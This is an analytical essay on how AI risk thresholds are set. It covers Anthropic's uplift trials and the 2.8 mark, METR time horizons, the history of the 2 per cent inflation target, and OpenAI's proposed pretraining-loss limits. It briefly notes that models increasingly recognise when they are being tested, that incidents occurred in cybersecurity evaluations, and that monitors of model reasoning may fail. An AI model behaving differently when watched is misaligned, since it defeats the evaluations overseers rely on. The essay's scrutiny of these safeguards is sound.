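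Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the easiest alternative for an attacker. It also measures success against what people could achieve with 2023 tools. Without this fixed baseline, the measured uplift could shrink as freely available chatbots improved, even though attackers would be no less capable.

The control group scored 25 per cent (± 13 points) on average, participants with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent (± 13), and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent (± 11). Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

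Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The only reason it gave was that its "threat analysis" indicated these figures. A number as specific as 2.8 seems to have been calculated, and Anthropic mentions using a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift. But it did not publish the model's assumptions with the figures.

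It acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill, but used a similar uplift mark to be conservative. That choice is conservative only if a model helps people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. Nobody can check results on written plans against real attacks, the way researchers could check car emissions tests against emissions on the road.

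### How uncertain the ratio was

To reach 2.8, participants with Opus 4 would have needed an average of 70 per cent, only seven points more than they scored. Pushing both averages to the ends of their margins gives a lowest ratio of 50/38, or 1.3, and a highest of 76/12, or 6.3. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because the two averages are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions at once. A standard method treats the errors as independent and accepts a ratio *r* if

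|63 − 25*r*| ≤ √(13² + (13*r*)²)

The left side is the distance between the results and a ratio of exactly *r*, and the right side is the combined margin of error. For a ratio of 2.8, the left side is 7 and the right side is about 39, so 2.8 fits easily. For a ratio of 5, the two sides are 62 and 66, so 5 only just fits. Ratios from 1.6 to 5.4 fit.

That calculation assumes the published margins are 95 per cent margins of error, but Anthropic did not define them. They could instead be standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants differed, or standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95 per cent margins.

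| Meaning of "± 13" | Plausible range for Opus 4 | Marks inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, with nine people per group | About 1.8 to 4 | 2.8 |
| 95 per cent margin of error | 1.6 to 5.4 | 2.8 and 5 |
| Standard error | About 1 upward, with no upper limit | 2.8 and 5 |

The last range has no upper limit because the control group's true average could then be close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group. If one person in a control group of nine had scored 27 points lower, the group's average would have been 22 per cent and the ratio 2.86, which is over the mark.

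The upper mark had a different flaw, in that no model could have reached it in this trial unless the control group had done worse. With the control group at 25 per cent, perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two averages, the highest possible result was 0.75.

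### "Below" and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic judged 2.53 close enough to the lower mark that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3", so it released the model with its stricter safeguards. A company that applied the mark literally could have declared the risk acceptable.

The two readings assign the burden of proof differently. A ratio of 2.53 is a pass if a model counts as safe until a test shows otherwise, but it is inconclusive if the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, because the true ratio could easily be 3. Anthropic called most of its tests "rule-out" evaluations, designed to show with confidence that a model lacks an ability, as its safety policy then required.

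The other biology tests of Opus 4 gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50 per cent ruled out the dangerous ability, a score above 80 per cent ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Deloitte's specialists, who had no numerical threshold, thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process.

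Sonnet 4's scores on the two virology tasks, 55 and 63.5 per cent, were also in the middle zone. Anthropic emphasised that they were below the upper mark and gave the model its lighter standard. Deloitte's specialists and the planning trial both supported that decision, although the trial's support was weaker than it appeared. If the published margins are standard deviations, Sonnet 4's plausible ratio ran from about 1.2 to 2.7, just under the 2.8 mark. If they are 95 per cent margins, it ran from 1.0 to 3.6, so Anthropic could not have ruled out a ratio of 2.8 for Sonnet 4 either.

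So the mark did not make Anthropic complacent about Opus 4, although the company had a commercial reason to accept a pass. It may have mattered more for Sonnet 4. People who used that model scored 17 points higher than the control group, a gain that might have looked more worrying without a published mark of 2.8 to compare it with.

### Two kinds of saturation

A test is usually called saturated when models score so close to the highest achievable score that the test can no longer distinguish between them. That score may be below 100 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, contain errors, so scores much above 93 per cent are impossible without cheating (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). According to Epoch AI, most of the multiple-choice tests of biological risk that developers describe publicly have saturated quickly.

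A pass mark can become useless while the test can still tell models apart. Anthropic used a set of virology questions with images and set the mark at 22.1 per cent, the average score of experts. By the time it tested Claude Opus 4, even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed that mark, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. But *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that the model scored 57.4 per cent on the same test, compared with 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

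The expert average still appears in the 2026 results, but only as a point of comparison, because a mark that every new model passes cannot be used to decide which models need stronger safeguards. It is also hard to replace, because its meaning is obvious and there is no similar reason to choose 60 or 90 per cent as the next mark. The 80 per cent line on the long virology tasks has also nearly stopped distinguishing between models, since recent ones score between 79 and 100 per cent.

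Scores in trials with people do not reach the maximum so quickly, but the ratios between them can mislead. In a virology trial of Mythos Preview, the control group averaged 27 per cent and the best-assisted group 68 per cent, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for Opus 4 a year earlier was almost exactly the same, but the task was different, so the match does not show that the two models were equally helpful. Within the newer trial, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, an improvement that the ratio alone does not show.

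### Judgment in the 2026 evaluations

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so its difficult decisions are about whether a model crosses a higher threshold, CB-2. In an outside review of one such decision, MCNAIR describes the question as whether a model could replace the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but its system card for the model called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

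Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by asking teams to work on two demanding research scenarios with its help. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

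These results include many numbers but no threshold to compare them with. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 30 working days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough. The estimates also rest on weaker evidence than those of 2025. In the earlier trial, Anthropic measured what the control group could do without Claude, whereas here graders and participants guessed.

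OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity has no score. OpenAI refers to flaws in "many" well-protected systems, and evaluators have to decide how many that is. OpenAI based its August announcement about Astra, since released as GPT-6 Astra, on test results and expert assessments.

Developers can also do without a pass mark by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. The Frontier Model Forum describes such comparisons as a common way to clear models that are not among the most advanced. They take little effort and are fairly reliable, but a mistake about the stronger model carries over to every weaker model cleared by comparison with it.

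Another substitute is a survey of a company's own staff, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to asking what fraction of the work AI does, because having AI changes which work a company takes on. If AI writes nine programs that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, and a person writes the tenth, AI has done 90 per cent of the programming, but research may be no faster.

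Judgment is also needed when a threshold is numerical but the measurement is rough. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, refers to a doubled pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment put the current pace at about twice the earlier one, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

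### METR's 50 per cent convention

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which gauges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The headline figure is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

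The curve has two adjustable values and can be written as

odds of success = (*H* / *t*)^*b*

where *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, which makes *b* about 0.8. The rest of the curve follows:

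| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80 per cent | 25 minutes |
| 90 per cent | About 9 minutes (calculated) |
| 99 per cent | About 30 seconds (calculated) |

The last row follows from the formula, but it isn't a usable estimate. METR (2026) says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed 99 per cent of the time, and every model's horizon would appear to be zero.

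The 80 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from the same curve as the 50 per cent figure, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can flatten the curve and appear to get worse at 80 per cent. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones extend it. On that view, GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon should have been two or three minutes instead of 25.

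Mythos Preview's 50 per cent time horizon had passed 16 hours by May 2026, and METR considered measurements above that length unreliable with its existing tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the model's 80 per cent horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. No model met the threshold on work that depends on judgment.

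At that pace, a fivefold increase in the horizon takes a little over eight months, and the 50 per cent horizon has been around five times the 80 per cent one. A policy that required safeguards at a one-week horizon would therefore apply about eight months later if it used the 80 per cent rate instead of the 50 per cent rate.

The right success rate for a threshold depends on the use, and METR did not choose 50 per cent as a measure of danger. Some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. An attacker who can try again without being caught can succeed with a much lower rate. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. However, a model's repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its 50 per cent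 horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Any policy based on a single model's horizon would have to allow for large errors. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The estimate was about 14.5 hours before METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed that figure to 8 or 20. METR (2026) reports that the correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent but affected older models less.

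The trend in time horizons is much more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This matters more to an evaluator with a pass mark, who needs the figure for one model, than to a forecaster, who can rely mainly on the trend. Equal multiples of a horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) calculates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

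### Fixed marks or judgment

The argument for a fixed mark is that a company sets it before seeing the results. By the time the results arrive, the company may have spent heavily on the model and promised customers a release date, and it can interpret almost any result in a reassuring way. A published mark also lets outsiders check the decision. Without one, a company that compares each model only with its predecessor can approve a long series of small increases in dangerous capability without deciding that the total is acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's judgments usually lead to good decisions, but doubts that its method would catch the model that is finally dangerous enough to matter.

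Opus 4 is the best argument for using judgment over a fixed mark, because applying the 2.8 mark literally would have given the model lighter safeguards than Anthropic's judgment did. People using judgment can also consider evidence that no one thought to include in a test. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that this is more common than the company believes.

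Much of the trouble with the 2.8 mark came from the lack of a rule for uncertain results. A company could publish such a rule in advance, for example by promising stronger safeguards unless the whole plausible range is below the mark. Opus 4 would have failed that test however its margins were interpreted, so Anthropic would not have needed to use discretion. The rule would also give developers a reason to run larger trials. If the published 13 points were the spread among participants, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group, instead of eight to ten, to show that a ratio of 2.5 was reliably below 2.8.

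Such a rule could still let evaluators add safeguards after a pass but not remove them after a failure. That would have allowed Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 while preventing a company from explaining away a bad result. But a company that knows it can't argue with a failure has more reason to set a lenient mark. Outsiders could detect that only if the company published the threat analysis behind the mark, which Anthropic did not do for its mark of 2.8.

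## The 2 per cent inflation target

Central banks in most rich countries aim for inflation of about 2 per cent a year. New Zealand set the first of these targets with less analysis than Anthropic claims to have for its uplift threshold of 2.8. But inflation targets have lasted for more than 30 years, and people now rely on them in wage agreements, mortgages and bonds.

### A remark on television

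Prices in New Zealand rose by around 10 to 15 per cent a year for much of the 1970s and 1980s. By early 1988 the Labour government had brought inflation down to single figures. Don Brash, who became governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand later that year, recalls in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* that the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried the public would expect the Bank to settle for 5 to 7 per cent.

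On 1 April 1988 Douglas said in a television interview that he wanted inflation of "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent" within about two years. In *Mr Sherwin discusses the origins of New Zealand's inflation targeting regime* (1999), Sherwin, then a deputy governor, says that Douglas had not consulted officials and that the announcement surprised the Reserve Bank as much as everyone else. *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (Works in Progress, 2025) adds that Douglas had told his advisers the day before that he wanted to show the government's commitment, but they left the meeting unsure how seriously to take him.

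Officials then turned the remark into a target of 0 to 2 per cent, adding a percentage point to the top of Douglas's range because the price index of the time tended to overstate inflation. Michael Reddell, who headed the Bank's monetary policy unit, said they settled on the target "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off". *Inflation targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) describes the range as primarily a communications device, meant to convince the public that the government would keep fighting inflation. A law that took effect in February 1990 made price stability the Bank's main task and required the minister and the governor to agree on a public target.

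Douglas gives a simpler account in Reuters' *The mouse that roared* (2023): "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck." This conflicts with the Bank's own histories, which show that the original range was 0 to 2 per cent, with a midpoint of 1. New Zealand widened the range to 0 to 3 per cent in 1996 and moved it to 1 to 3 in 2002, so 2 became the midpoint 14 years after the 1988 interview. The Bank had found no clear evidence that average inflation of 2 per cent would be better or worse for long-run growth than 1.5.

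### How other countries arrived at 2

Canada followed in February 1991 with a plan to bring inflation down to between 1 and 3 per cent by 1995. Other central bankers asked why the Bank of Canada would risk its reputation on a promise it would probably break. They had some reason for doubt, because the likely outcomes in the Bank's forecasts extended well beyond the target range. But inflation fell to 1.5 per cent by 1992, partly because of a recession, and averaged 1.9 per cent until 2018.

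Sherwin lists the targets other countries had adopted by 1999: 2 per cent in Sweden, Finland and Spain, 2.5 per cent in Britain, and an average of 2 to 3 per cent in Australia. The figures are close but not identical, which is consistent with governments copying the idea and then setting their own numbers. Mervyn King, then chief economist at the Bank of England, said that conversations with New Zealand's central bankers had influenced the idea of a British target but that the details were "home grown".

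The US Federal Reserve did not publish an inflation target until January 2012, although its officials had discussed lowering inflation from 3 to 2 per cent at a private meeting in July 1996. Bernanke (2012), in *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, said that the announcement did not change how the Fed conducted policy and was meant to make policy more transparent and predictable. According to the campaign group Positive Money, the European Central Bank redefined its goal as a "symmetric" 2 per cent in its 2021 review. Under a symmetric target, a central bank considers inflation below the target as undesirable as inflation above it.

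Central banks now have better reasons for the number than New Zealand had in 1988. In *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, a speech he gave as Fed chair, Powell (2025) explained that 2 per cent inflation is low enough for households and businesses to ignore, but high enough to leave the Fed some room to cut interest rates in a downturn. Those are good reasons for a low positive number, but they don't explain why it should be 2 per cent rather than 1.5 or 2.5.

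### Two meanings of anchoring

Economists call inflation expectations anchored when people's long-run forecasts stop moving with each new inflation figure. Suppose a rise in oil prices pushes inflation from 2 to 5 per cent for a year. If workers and employers expect 5 per cent to last, they will agree on larger pay rises, companies will raise prices to cover them, and inflation may well stay at 5. If they expect inflation to return to 2 per cent, they will agree on smaller rises, which makes the target easier to meet. The target is partly a focal point, since a company setting its prices has to guess what other companies will do.

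Unlike anchored inflation expectations, psychological anchoring doesn't require trust. The people who watched Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune had no reason to believe its number had anything to do with Africa, but it moved their estimates anyway. Anchored inflation expectations depend on people believing that the central bank can and will bring inflation back to its target, so a government can't stabilise expectations just by announcing a number.

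Britain's experience suggests announcing a target is not enough. In September 1992 the pound fell out of Europe's system of linked exchange rates, and investors' long-run inflation expectations, inferred from bond prices, jumped by about 2.5 percentage points in a week. The government announced an inflation target the following month, with no noticeable effect on those expectations.

### Testing expectations with bond prices

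That measure of expectations comes from Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, published in 2010. They compared ordinary government bonds with bonds whose payments rise with inflation. For each kind, they calculated the interest rate that investors wanted for a single year, nine years in the future:

Rate for the tenth year = 10 × (ten-year yield) − 9 × (nine-year yield)

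If ordinary bonds yield 5 per cent over ten years and 4.95 per cent over nine, the rate for the tenth year is 5.45 per cent. If inflation-linked bonds yield 2.45 per cent over both periods, their rate for the tenth year is also 2.45 per cent. Investors want the difference of 3 percentage points as compensation for the inflation they expect in that year and for the risk that their forecast is wrong.

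If investors trust the central bank, this week's economic news should barely change the inflation they expect in ten years' time. Gürkaynak and colleagues measured the surprise in each official statistic by subtracting professional forecasters' median prediction from the published figure. They then checked whether the compensation for inflation moved that day. In the table, a typical surprise is one standard deviation, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

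| Country and period | Published target | Kinds of news with a statistically significant effect | Effect of a typical surprise in core consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2005 | No | 5 of 7 | +1.5 basis points |
| Britain, 1993 to April 1997 | Yes | 4 of 7 | +2.6 basis points |
| Britain, July 1998 to 2005 | Yes | 1 of 7 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Sweden, May 1996 to 2005 | Yes | 0 of 8 | −0.3 (not significant) |

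The two British periods are the most informative, because the country had a target in both. Until 1997 a politician, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, set interest rates, and investors doubted that he would raise them when doing so was unpopular. On 6 May 1997 Gordon Brown unexpectedly gave that power to the Bank of England. The compensation investors demanded for long-run inflation fell by 0.75 percentage points that day, and economic news soon stopped raising it.

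The American result is harder to interpret. The United States had kept inflation low without a target, and it differs from Britain and Sweden in many other ways. The daily movements were also small, although they could add up over several months. But surveys of forecasters support the same conclusion. In late 2001, about two-thirds of British forecasters expected inflation to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target a little over two years later. Only a third of American forecasters agreed on about 2.5 per cent for the next decade, and the rest were spread between 1.5 and 3.2 per cent.

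### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Those tests covered fairly calm years. After the pandemic, many countries had their highest inflation in four decades, and the Fed raised its interest rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. Inflation then fell much closer to 2 per cent without the painful rise in unemployment that had accompanied earlier efforts to lower it. When New Zealand first brought inflation within its target range, between 1988 and 1991, unemployment rose from 6.4 to 11 per cent, though a stock market crash and the government's other reforms probably contributed.

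Powell calls anchored expectations critical to the Fed's success. He is defending his own institution's record and acknowledges that the end of supply disruptions also helped. But long-run expectations still matched the target in August 2025, after more than four years of inflation above it. That would be hard to explain if people simply expected recent inflation to continue.

Confidence in the target may also have made the Fed slow to respond. In December 2021 the median forecast among its officials was that core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would fall to 2.7 per cent by the end of 2022 with an interest rate of only 0.9 per cent. Private forecasters predicted much the same. Both groups may have assumed that inflation would return to 2 per cent because it usually had, or misjudged how long the supply disruptions would last.

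### The case for 4 per cent

Central banks fight recessions by cutting interest rates, but they can't easily cut them below zero. If lenders normally want 1 per cent more than inflation, a 2 per cent target leads to an interest rate of about 3 per cent, which the bank can cut by three points. A 4 per cent target would allow a cut of five points.

This became a practical problem in the financial crisis of 2008. In *Rethinking Macroeconomic Policy*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, Blanchard, Dell'Ariccia and Mauro (2010) cited estimates that the Fed would have cut its rate by another 3 to 5 percentage points if it could have. They asked whether 4 per cent inflation would do much more harm than 2 per cent, and whether expectations would be any harder to anchor at that level. They did not recommend 4 per cent outright. Governments could correct some of the harm, such as that from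 tax brackets that fail to rise with prices. A greater danger was that people would start linking wages automatically to inflation, which would make each rise in prices harder to contain.

The main objection to changing the target is that people may trust the second number less than the first, because a central bank that moves its target once could do so again. McDermott and Williams concede that New Zealand's many revisions could have undermined public faith in the target, but they defend each one as a response to experience or to the public's goals.

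Experience suggests that trust in a target can survive a small change. In December 2003 Britain replaced its target of 2.5 per cent with one of 2 per cent on a different price index. The new index usually rose more slowly, so the change effectively raised the target by slightly less than half a point. Long-run compensation for inflation rose by about 0.4 points and stayed there for the next two years, as it should have if investors trusted the new target as much as the old. Trust was less complete in New Zealand. Long-run expectations there also rose as soon as the country moved its target range up in 2002, but they then stayed so close to the top of the range that in 2012 the government and the central bank agreed to emphasise the midpoint.

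A move to 4 per cent would be much larger and hard to time. Raising the target when inflation is above 2 per cent looks like an excuse for missing the old one. When inflation is too low and interest rates are near zero, the central bank may be unable to reach 4 per cent, so it could miss the new target too.

Raising the target from 2 to 4 per cent would hurt people who had relied on the old number, even if everyone believed the central bank would keep to the new one. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 in today's money if inflation averages 2 per cent, but only $68 if it averages 4. Lenders who had agreed to fixed payments would lose and borrowers would gain. A central bank could reduce this transfer by announcing the change years in advance, but many mortgages and government bonds last for decades, so the change would still affect some existing contracts.

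### Reviews that kept the number

The Fed has tried to get some of the benefits of a higher target without changing the number. In 2020 it said that after long periods of inflation below 2 per cent, it would probably aim for inflation moderately above that level for a while. Inflation rose much higher within months, for other reasons, and the Fed dropped the strategy in its 2025 review. The 2 per cent goal "was not a focus of the review", according to the Federal Reserve's *2025 Review* (2025).

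The ECB (2025) also confirmed its 2 per cent target that summer. Khaleej Times (2025) reported that the bank's main change was a promise to act forcefully when inflation was far too high, as well as when it was far too low. Both central banks thus revised how they would pursue the target but kept the number. Reliance on the target is a good reason to keep it, but it also means that the question Blanchard and colleagues asked in 2010 may go unanswered for a long time.

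### Why people came to rely on it

Governments in New Zealand had promised to control inflation before Douglas did, and gave up when the drawbacks became clear. His target became useful because the Reserve Bank met it, a year ahead of schedule, and people began to plan for low inflation. The more they relied on it, the more disruptive it became to correct. Evidence that 3 per cent would have been a better choice in 1990 would therefore not by itself justify moving to 3 per cent now.

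People could learn to rely on the target because they could see whether the central bank was meeting it. Governments regularly publish figures for inflation, which is what the public cares about, whereas the threshold of 10^26 training operations has survived in American law without a comparable record of results. Earlier targets used the money supply as a proxy for inflation, and Canada largely met its own while inflation averaged 8 per cent. The Fed still declines to set a numerical goal for employment because nobody can directly measure the maximum level, which also changes for reasons unrelated to monetary policy.

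The central bank also had to be able to act on the inflation figures, which the Bank of England could not do until 1997, and it had to answer for the results. New Zealand's law required its Reserve Bank to publish regular reports for Parliament to examine, and made the governor personally responsible for the target. When Brash asked why the agreement was with him and not with the Bank, the minister replied that the government couldn't fire the whole Bank but could fire him.

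Early agreements also let the Reserve Bank subtract the effects of shocks outside its control, so it helped calculate the figure others used to judge it. The Bank found it harder and harder to decide what to leave out, and McDermott and Williams admit that this exposed it to accusations of manipulating the result. By 1999 it no longer relied on that calculation. When inflation missed the target, the Bank had to explain why, and its non-executive directors judged the explanation.

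## A proposed limit based on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of OpenAI's models and asked developers to agree on limits based partly on them, but he named no limit himself. New Zealand's inflation target developed in nearly the opposite order, with a minister giving a number on television before officials had worked out the details. Because nobody has chosen a number for the AI limits yet, it is possible to predict what negotiators would choose if the published figures influenced them.

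### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, an evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm and reverses its sign. The loss is the average of the results over all *N* tokens, and perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity:

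Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92. The loss is their average, about 1.00, which gives a perplexity of about 2.7. This is about the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

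OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures, and the perplexities below follow from the formula.

| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports or expects at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began producing major results in mathematics |
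| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities" |

### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques for building AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because a computer can store a token in fewer bits when the model rates it as likely. At GPT-3.5's loss, each token of the test code takes about 1.43 bits, and at a loss of 0.76 it takes about 1.10. On this view, loss is closer to the source of a model's abilities than any list of tasks, and it might reflect progress that nobody had thought to test for.

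Pachocki extrapolated the range of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress, and says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range is therefore a rough forecast that something important will happen, and Pachocki gives no particular reason to think that a model at 0.71 would be safe.

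He also expects the main methods of checking models' behaviour to get worse as models improve. He therefore wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key paragraph, which gives a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning as one example of a milestone.

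Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's essay does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Three of Pachocki's colleagues soon told critics that he was not making a specific proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

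Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not specify a number, an inspector or a penalty.

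The two essays don't settle how much monitoring is enough, which is the most important question. A loss of 0.70 is easy to write into an agreement, but developers could disagree for months about whether a new tool qualified as "a successor to today's monitors." Negotiators may well spend their time on the terms that already have figures.

### A sevenfold acceleration

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

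A developer at 0.76 would take about two years and nine months to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. A limit that seemed distant in 2025 would now begin to constrain the leading developers within months of an agreement.

The second line covers only about nine months, so its slope depends on a few models. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That change could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but it came too early to explain a sudden fall in 2026.

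The flat part of the curve is a bigger problem for the proposal. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet OpenAI's models became far more capable, mainly through reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from rewards. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

### Kaplan's reply

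Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, made this objection with numbers on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's essay and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

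Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic maintains. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

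Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure with almost no downside, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Unlike a carmaker that wanted its cars to score well on the emissions test, a developer near a loss limit would want its model to score badly, and could change its training methods so that the loss got worse while the model remained just as capable.

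*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that at once. A subtler version might give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1 per cent of the test. This would add about 0.13 to the loss, equivalent to ten months of progress at the 2026 rate.

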